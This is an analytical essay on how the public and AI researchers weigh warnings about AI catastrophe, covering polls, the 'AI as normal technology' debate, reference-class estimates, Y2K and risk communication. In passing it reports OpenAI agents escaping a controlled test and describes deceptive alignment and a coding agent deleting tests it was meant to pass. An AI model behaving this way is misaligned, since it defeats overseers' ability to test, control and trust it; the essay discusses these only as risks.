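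Quinnipiac's answer options also left out accidents, which have caused some of the best-known disasters with earlier technologies. In the 2023 Axios poll, 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, a larger share than thought it could threaten humanity's existence. An accident can happen without anyone intending harm or the AI having aims of its own, so someone who mainly feared an AI accident like Chernobyl would have had to pick an option that didn't describe that fear.

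The 33% who chose autonomous agents had no experience of harm from them, though some had probably read about OpenAI's escaped agents a few weeks before. This is evidence against the idea that people fear only what they have lived through. Lived experience may explain part of the gap between 52% and 33%, but the simpler explanation, that people see misuse as more common and likely, is at least as good.

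### What worries AI researchers

AI researchers also worry more about misuse, so this view can't come only from misunderstanding how AI works. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One of the questions was open-ended and asked what one thing worried them most about AI.

| Worry | Share of answers |
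|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

The last four rows add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use alone, though the true total may be lower because some answers counted under more than one heading. One researcher wrote that they worried about the way people deploy much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about rogue superintelligence.

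O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public both chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime most often as ways AI could harm people. They disagreed much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

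The agreement is weak evidence that past technology shapes fear of misuse. Researchers have used the same internet as everyone else, so they may have picked the same three harms because of their experience, because of their expertise, or because those harms are the most likely.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It is weaker evidence than that, because the question was about a person's biggest worry, not about how probable anything is. Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments are described below, cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Both results could be accurate, since a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about the misinformation they see every day.

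About half of the researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, was inevitable. Only 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Only about 5% of the people invited finished the survey. They did so two years before the incident at OpenAI, so researchers may well answer differently now.

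### Do warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms?

People often complain that misalignment warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

The best test is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then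 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up one point. The effect is modest for warnings as extreme as human extinction, though participants read only headlines and opening lines.

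The effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent:

| Rating of present harms after catastrophe headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 difference suggests distraction, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few differences will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 difference was clearly significant. If anything, headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

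Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but thought either would have about the same impact if it occurred. That is hard to take literally when one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Like the Germans in Brauner and colleagues' study, they were probably expressing a general feeling. A warning that only adds to that feeling may not change what people think will happen.

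The experiments measure what individuals think a few minutes after reading. Governments and funders have limited money and time, and a warning could change how they use them even if no reader becomes less worried about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and notes that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This evidence is reassuring but not decisive, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk.

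### How should a warner's record count?

Many people have heard false alarms about new technologies, so it is reasonable for them to ask how much weight to give another warning. The answer depends on how often people raise alarms about technologies that turn out to be harmless.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies (5%) are dangerous, and that warnings precede 90% of the dangerous ones. The table shows how strongly a warning indicates danger in two hypothetical scenarios.

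| Harmless technologies that attract a warning | Warnings about dangerous ones | Warnings about harmless ones | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 285 | 45 in 330, about 14% |
| 80% | 45 | 760 | 45 in 805, about 6% |

If a person thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, how much a warning should raise that estimate depends on how selectively people raise alarms. When they are selective, and a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to about 14%. When they raise the alarm about nearly everything, and a warning is only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real, the estimate rises to about 5.6%.

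Even in the first world, 285 of the 330 warnings (86%) were wrong. Somebody who remembered them could say truthfully that such warnings are usually false, and still be mistaken to ignore the next one. What they would have forgotten is the other 665 harmless technologies, which nobody warned about. People are unlikely to remember those, because there was no story to remember, so they probably tend to underrate warnings for this reason. (Whether past warnings about technology really were mostly wrong is a historical question, separate from the arithmetic.)

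The speaker's own record also matters. An engineer who has raised three alarms in thirty years, two of them justified, should be judged by a different ratio of justified to false alarms than a columnist who warns of a new threat every month. Grouping them together as "the doomsayers" ignores that difference.

Misalignment warnings are hard to judge in hindsight because they often include a probability but rarely a date. Reuters reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. If the decade passes safely, that won't show he was wrong, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely happen only about one time in ten. But listeners who heard only "AI could kill us all" will count the warning as a false alarm.

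### Do false alarms cost trust?

Tornado warnings are one of the few settings where researchers can observe how people respond to repeated false alarms, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon finds out whether a tornado came. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Studies of tornado warnings apply to AI only by analogy.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This suggests that people who have experienced many false alarms become less likely to take shelter, though death counts don't directly show whether they did.

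Survey results are more mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, which agrees with Simmons and Sutter. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. If anything, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

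Both surveys found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false had little to do with the actual rate in their county, so it is doubtful that residents were counting false alarms and discounting warnings accordingly. Counties with many false alarms could differ from others in ways that also affect how people behave, such as how many tornadoes arrive at night. Still, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning.

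False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies, and mostly by affecting people's general impression of whoever gave the warning. South Carolina residents, for example, gave little weight to their unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha when they decided whether to leave for the next storm.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect of false alarms. Tornado warnings come from a single public agency with no product to sell, while AI warnings come from rival companies, campaigners and academics. Everyone in the area also knows that tornadoes are real. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and some people may by now regard it as a false alarm. If so, polls don't show a drop in concern.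 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in November 2023, and 45% in the spring of 2026. But AI became far more capable over the same period, which could have hidden a loss of trust in the warnings.

### Warnings from people the public distrusts

Some of the best-known warnings come from the people building AI, whom few Americans trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain more power, although 71% thought they were also trying to make scientific and medical advances.

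Most people who distrust the leaders of AI companies evidently haven't dismissed warnings about AI. At least 47% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll (73 plus 74, minus 100) both distrusted those leaders and were concerned about human survival. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public believes the leaders, but this goes too far, because the rest may be unsure or may have got their fears elsewhere.

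People who think AI executives will say anything for money have less reason to believe their warnings, but also less reason to trust them to keep a dangerous system under control. The second doubt may well have more influence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Suspecting that a company leader's warning is advertising makes it weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that the leader would warn regardless of the facts, and that otherwise the leader is as selective as the warners in the first row of the table above. The leader would then warn about 95% of dangerous technologies and 65% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The warning would raise a prior of 5% that the technology is dangerous to about 7%, compared with 14% without the suspicion.

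Warnings should count for more when the speaker sacrifices something to give them, since fewer people would give such warnings if they didn't believe them. The researcher who left Anthropic gave up his job. Amodei's call for a slowdown, which his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported, is harder to interpret. Slowing down would reduce a company's sales, but a slowdown that all the leading companies agree on could also protect them from newcomers. No known experiment has varied how much a person sacrifices by giving a misalignment warning, so it is unclear whether listeners take this into account.

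When the Future of Life Institute surveyed people on who should decide how advanced AI develops, they ranked AI companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. Politicians are not an obvious alternative, because about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI and 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of it, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

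Politics may already affect how people respond to these warnings. Trump has resisted a slowdown in AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives may be discounting warnings that their own leader rejects, or liberals may have become more suspicious of technology companies for other reasons. The gap is smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

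## Is past technology a sound guide to AI risk?

Many people have watched alarm about a new technology rise and fade, and some expect alarm about AI to do the same. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, called the September warnings a "panic over rogue synthetic minds" and counted at least one wave of such warnings a year since 2023, when an open letter urged a pause on large AI experiments.

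Past technology is a fairly good guide to how fast AI will spread and how companies and governments will react to it. It is a much weaker guide to the chance of losing control of AI, because people can't agree on which past cases AI resembles and some kinds of disaster could never appear in the historical record.

### Radio addicts and comic books

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Few parents today would worry about a child listening to radio plays. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) places Preston's study in a long history of similar worries, from Greek philosophers who thought writing would damage society to critics of novels,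 comics, television, video games and social media.

Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public worries about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians gain from looking tough on it, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology becomes popular and the worry shifts to it.

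There is reason to discount some warnings, because when people worry about nearly every popular new medium, their worry is weak evidence about any one of them.

In Orben's account, however, evidence never settled whether the old technologies were harmful, and society moved on. For example, an American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Many of the alarms that people remember as false may never have been resolved.

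She also doubts that we can use past technologies to predict the effects of the next one, because the past is often too different from the future. The panics she studied were mostly about children's health and behaviour, not about machines resisting being switched off. Her history is therefore much more relevant to worries about children's use of chatbots than to warnings about misalignment.

### Warnings that proved right

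Other warnings about technology were correct. In the 1920s, scientists including Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Several workers had already died making the additive. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A British factory inspector reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type still in use until 1999.

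Lists of technology panics rarely include warnings that proved correct, because people usually call a worry a "panic" only if it turned out to be unjustified. Such lists will therefore consist mostly of false alarms, however many warnings were right. No known study has collected every serious warning about a technology and recorded which ones proved correct, so nobody can say how often such warnings are wrong.

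Lead and asbestos did their harm slowly enough that governments could still act after decades of delay. Orben quotes the writer David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, society has adapted to it, and controlling it has become difficult and expensive. A sudden harm might leave governments no time for even a late correction.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

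The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for learning from earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they group it with electricity and the internet.

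Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers can invent new AI methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and everyone else needs time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its use rather than its development, so slow adoption gives people time to respond to problems.

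They also argue that dangerous competition between companies is an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo now leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Finally, they expect organisations to test an AI system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

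Narayanan and Kapoor find the record of past technologies only partly reassuring. They describe social media as a case where market pressure failed and regulators were slow, partly because it is hard to prove that a platform caused a particular harm. They also expect AI to cause serious problems like those of the Industrial Revolution, including inequality and worse working conditions. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

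"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it considers, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then all but ruled out an impact. A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be worth acting on. Until those measurements came in, 2% was a sensible estimate and a good reason to keep tracking the asteroid.

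The escape of OpenAI's agents from a controlled test exposed a weakness in the argument from testing. Testing can't screen out a dangerous system that does its damage during the test. But the incident also fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because people discovered what had happened and could respond.

They have since made the limits of their view more explicit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that an AI able to improve its own design would still not become superintelligent, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving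 AI as a possible example.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will measure progress towards AI self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, although AI was improving rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check.

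### What critics think is different about AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The two most relevant here are that people can control AI well enough even if it is misaligned, and that governments can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that AI differs from every earlier technology because it may come to do anything a human can do, including managing other AIs. If so, the comparison with steamboats fails in an important respect. Steamboats became safer because inspectors understood boilers and could shut down dangerous ships. Every remedy in Narayanan and Kapoor's history depends on people who can check the technology, and people may be unable to check an AI that is better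 at inspection than they are.

An AI that pursues its own aims would also respond to attempts to stop it, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course when people prepare for it. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) makes the related point that killing every last human by accident is difficult, but something that pursues a goal is more likely to kill everyone.

Software can also copy itself. A faulty car endangers the people near it, while an AI agent that escaped could run on many computers at once. Viruses copy themselves too, which suggests that an escaped AI has more in common with a laboratory leak than with a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, and rely on better cybersecurity and other outside defences to contain it.

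A well-known argument compares AI with the arrival of humans. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also quoted by Freitas-Groff, finds the argument suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

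Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Bostrom by arguing that humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their brains, and that AI is one of those tools. They think people who use AI to look for deception in other AI systems should be able to keep up, especially since they can examine a system from the inside. The main disagreement is perhaps over whether people can build AI helpers that they have good reason to trust. If they can, the old methods of inspection may still work. If the helpers might be misaligned too, no earlier technology offers a precedent, because earlier inspection tools had no motives.

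Some of the argument is about why people hold these views. The critic oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high probability of catastrophe has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. Both explanations may be right, but they are not evidence about AI itself.

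### How the answer depends on the reference class

In The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Narayanan about whether AI is like a new species, so that comparisons with past technologies fail, or similar enough to past technological revolutions for them to serve as a guide. In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to put numbers on such comparisons in what he calls a rough exercise. The table gives some of his figures. Those for nuclear war and bioterrorism are his yearly figures multiplied by 50.

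| AI grouped with | What counts as a disaster | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | The maker recalls the model within 50 years | 58.5% |
| Car parts | A defect in the part kills the owner | About 1 in 300 million |
| Nuclear weapons | War ends civilisation for good within 50 years | 1 in 40,000 |
| Biological weapons | Terrorists kill everyone within 50 years | About 1 in 1,800 |
| The arrival of humans | A species of large animal dies out | 50% |
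| The arrival of any great ape | A species of large animal dies out | 6% |
| The arrival of any primate | A species of large animal dies out | 0.1% |

The highest and lowest figures both come from cars. A recall is far too mild to represent an AI catastrophe, and one driver's death is very different from everyone's death. Freitas-Groff therefore considers product defects one of his least informative classes.

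The last three rows all start from the fact that about half of all large animal species died out after humans spread across the world. Freitas-Groff divides 50% by eight because there are eight species of great ape and, as far as he knows, the other seven have never wiped out another species. Dividing by the 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The right row depends on which feature of humans caused the extinctions. Someone who thinks it was an intelligence far beyond any rival's will ignore the other apes and primates and use 50%.

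Even that figure rests on a single event. Freitas-Groff says the comparison could overstate the danger, because animals didn't design humans, test them or decide when to release them, but could also understate it, because an AI might improve itself in ways that humans can't.

Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by known threats to human survival such as asteroids and engineered diseases. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the reference classes. Ruth and Omar, the invented listeners with priors of 1% and 20%, could both defend those priors with a reference class of roughly this kind. Most Americans probably use neither of Freitas-Groff's preferred classes, since they most often think of chatbots when they hear "AI".

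In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no help in estimating how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They note that when an insurer estimates a driver's risk, choosing a different reasonable group of similar drivers changes the estimate by perhaps 20%, whereas with AI, choosing a different comparison changes it by orders of magnitude.

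In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% or more, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Among people with strong records of forecasting other events, the median estimate was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Freitas-Groff expected this objection, which people call "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with a new comparison. He replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low number, a modest claim that the table supports.

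Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also weakens any claim that the danger is negligible. If no set of past cases can justify an estimate of 10%, none can justify an estimate of one in a million. They use history to understand how companies and institutions behave, which requires examples of similar behaviour rather than a count of disasters. But someone who says "we have heard this about every new technology" is counting past cases, and so needs a class of cases that AI belongs to.

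### What can twenty safe technologies show?

Suppose someone lists 20 major technologies, from the steam engine to the smartphone, and notes that none has caused a global catastrophe. By Laplace's rule, the one applied to Vesuvius, the chance that the next technology causes one is (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 4.5%.

The list is also compatible with a considerably higher risk. If each technology had a risk *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would turn out safe is:

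(1 − *p*)^20

If the risk were 14%, the chance of this record would be about 5%. Statisticians often reject an assumption that gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, the record would rule out risks above 14% but not lower ones.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before looking at any cases, every possible risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Freitas-Groff instead uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives more weight to risks near 0% and 100%. For a clean record, his method estimates the risk as 0.5 divided by one more than the number of technologies.

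| Technologies, all safe so far | Laplace's rule | Freitas-Groff's method | Highest risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1% |

Freitas-Groff applied this method to his own lists of inventions that people might have found threatening and got estimates between 0.6% and 6.3% over fifty years. He notes that the results depend heavily on the starting assumption because the record contains no extinctions.

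These estimates also depend on the length of the list. Adding zips, staplers and electric kettles can bring it to 300 technologies, which gives an estimate of 0.3%. A list of only three technologies that scientists have seriously suspected of being able to end civilisation, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, gives an estimate of 20%. It is also too early to count some of these technologies as safe. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without a global war, but they could still cause one.

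The arithmetic also applies to AI only if AI is representative of the same class as past technologies. Drawing 20 white balls from a bag is evidence about the next ball from that bag, but not about a ball from a different one. Critics of the "normal technology" view think that AI belongs to a different class, and more examples of technologies like kettles can't show that they are wrong.

Twenty safe technologies are strong evidence against the idea that half of all major inventions end in catastrophe, but hardly anyone believes that. They can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and much of the disagreement about AI lies roughly in that range.

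### Nobody is left to record an extinction

If a past technology had ended humanity, nobody would be alive to record it. Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets, 20 technologies arrive, each with a 10% chance of wiping out the inhabitants, and that on another 1,000 planets the technologies are harmless. After all 20 have arrived, about 122 of the dangerous planets and all 1,000 of the safe ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all of these surviving planets would find that no technology had ever wiped out their population.

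One view is that the record is no evidence about extinction risk, because anyone able to check it will find no extinction, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The opposing view is that 1,000 of the 1,122 surviving planets (89%) are safe, so survivors should still think their own planet is probably safe. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning is right.

Freitas-Groff thinks this problem matters less for recent human-made threats, such as nuclear war, because people haven't lived with them long enough for survival to have distorted the record much.

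Smaller catastrophes don't have this problem. If a technology had killed a billion people, the survivors would know. None has, and that is evidence about technologies that can do enormous damage without killing everyone.

For some hazards, scientists can also use small events to estimate the chance of large ones. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid strikes and use them to calculate how often a huge one should happen. Freitas-Groff took a similar approach to incidents in which AI systems had killed people, but none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data.

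This method would work badly for "deceptive alignment", a kind of misalignment researchers worry about, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use but causes harm once it has enough power. Such a system might cause no small accidents, so years without incidents would offer little reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can deal with.

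### The Year 2000 bug

Some technologies may look safe only because people acted on a warning. The Year 2000 bug is a much-disputed example. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager warned about this in the magazine *Computerworld*, under the headline "Doomsday 2000". Companies and governments then checked and repaired their systems, at a cost usually estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

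Many people remember the millennium bug as a false alarm. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on repairs than the United States or Britain, but also had few problems. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, the least prepared countries should have suffered most. On this view, most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed.

People who defend the repairs reply that some of these countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Some faults did occur. Years before 2000, shop terminals rejected credit cards due to expire that year. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The Pentagon temporarily lost the use of a system that processed spy satellite data.

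The bug was therefore real, but nobody knows how much damage the repairs prevented. The quiet January is weak evidence either way, because it was likely both if the repairs had averted a disaster and if no disaster had been coming. The experience of the less prepared countries is better evidence, and it suggests that at least some of the money was wasted.

Cases like this could make a large difference to estimates of risk. Suppose that 4 of the 20 technologies on the list would have caused a catastrophe if people had ignored the warnings. Since none of the 20 did, Laplace's rule still gives a 4.5% chance that the next technology will cause one, provided that people keep responding to warnings as they did before. But someone deciding whether to ignore a warning needs to know the chance of catastrophe when nobody responds, which the rule puts at 5 in 22, or about 23%.

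The four cases are invented, and the true number could be zero. To find it, historians would have to judge what would have happened if people had ignored each warning, and they still disagree about the Year 2000 bug more than 25 years later.

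## How should warnings be put to people with different experiences of technology?

Past technologies can't show how likely people are to lose control of AI, so anyone who warns of that danger has to describe an uncertain risk to people with very different experiences of technology. One listener may happily use a chatbot every day, while another may wish Instagram had never existed.

Advisers disagree about how to warn people with different experiences of technology, mainly because the advisers have different aims. Some want people to act, for example by signing a petition. Others want people to be about as confident in each claim as the evidence allows.

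### Informing people and mobilising them

Both aims often call for the same message, but not always. Ruth and Omar, the invented listeners with priors of 1% and 20%, should end up at about 5% and 56% after a warning with a likelihood ratio of 5. A campaigner might count Ruth as a failure, since she still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and probably won't sign anything. A message that raised her to 56% too would help the campaign, but it would make her far more confident of a catastrophe than the warning justifies.

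Health researchers have run into this conflict between disclosing uncertainty and persuading people to take precautions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials in Norway and the United States that showed people evidence on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Participants who learned how uncertain the evidence was were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. That is a sensible reaction, but an official who only wanted more people to wear glasses would have left out the uncertainty.

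An informal poll about AI had a similar result. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, describes a survey of about 570 Americans by Nathan Young and a colleague. They asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power, showed them one argument that it was dangerous, and asked again. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. When counterarguments were listed under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Someone who wanted people to have accurate beliefs would still include the good counterarguments, though a campaigner would leave them out.

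The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least, possibly because it gave people good reason to worry less. A commenter pointed out that it seemed to put experts' estimates at around 5%, while respondents had started at 24% on average (the median was 11%). The poll is weak evidence, though, since only about 45 people saw each of the 11 arguments in the main round. Respondents also rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the 11.

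Concern can also rise for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Stories about an individual victim raised concern more than stories that gave statistics on the same problem. The most compelling story, about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one that hadn't come from the news. One reader of the study objected that concern is a poor target unless people also understand something true.

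Messages can also lower concern for poor reasons. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious as humans are. The definition seemed to reassure interview and focus group participants who had thought AI might take over. They then found it easier to discuss how people design and use AI, which was what the institute wanted. But an AI system can be misaligned and cause trouble without being conscious, as when a coding agent deletes the tests it was told to pass.

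Campaigners may have less need to exaggerate than they think. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups for *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In the first round, participants supported six measures, such as making AI companies report worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe.

### Should a warning start with everyday harms?

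In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for starting with everyday harms. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they say openly that they want public pressure for regulation. They think talk of extinction doesn't move people to act because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

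The last reason concerns lived experience. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, looks like a counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people then still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of AI. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and few of the film's American viewers had lived in a bombed city.

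To compare messages, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages, and on each screen picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them rate every message as important.

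Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them works. One of the 18 would have come last even if all of them could persuade people to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure people's beliefs before and after they saw the messages, or check whether anyone took action. In their focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, so even the winning theme may not produce much political pressure. They concede that they have no direct evidence that their three psychological explanations apply to AI.

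Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than messages about existential risk, which suggests that the size of a danger isn't the main obstacle. People can picture a bomb or a nerve agent, but a message about extinction may leave them wondering how anyone would die.

The strategy also depends on whether anger about chatbots and teenage suicide leads to safety testing, outside audits and liability rules, which might later help against worse dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this process with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they admit that public pressure could fade after a measure such as age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI agent that escapes a test.

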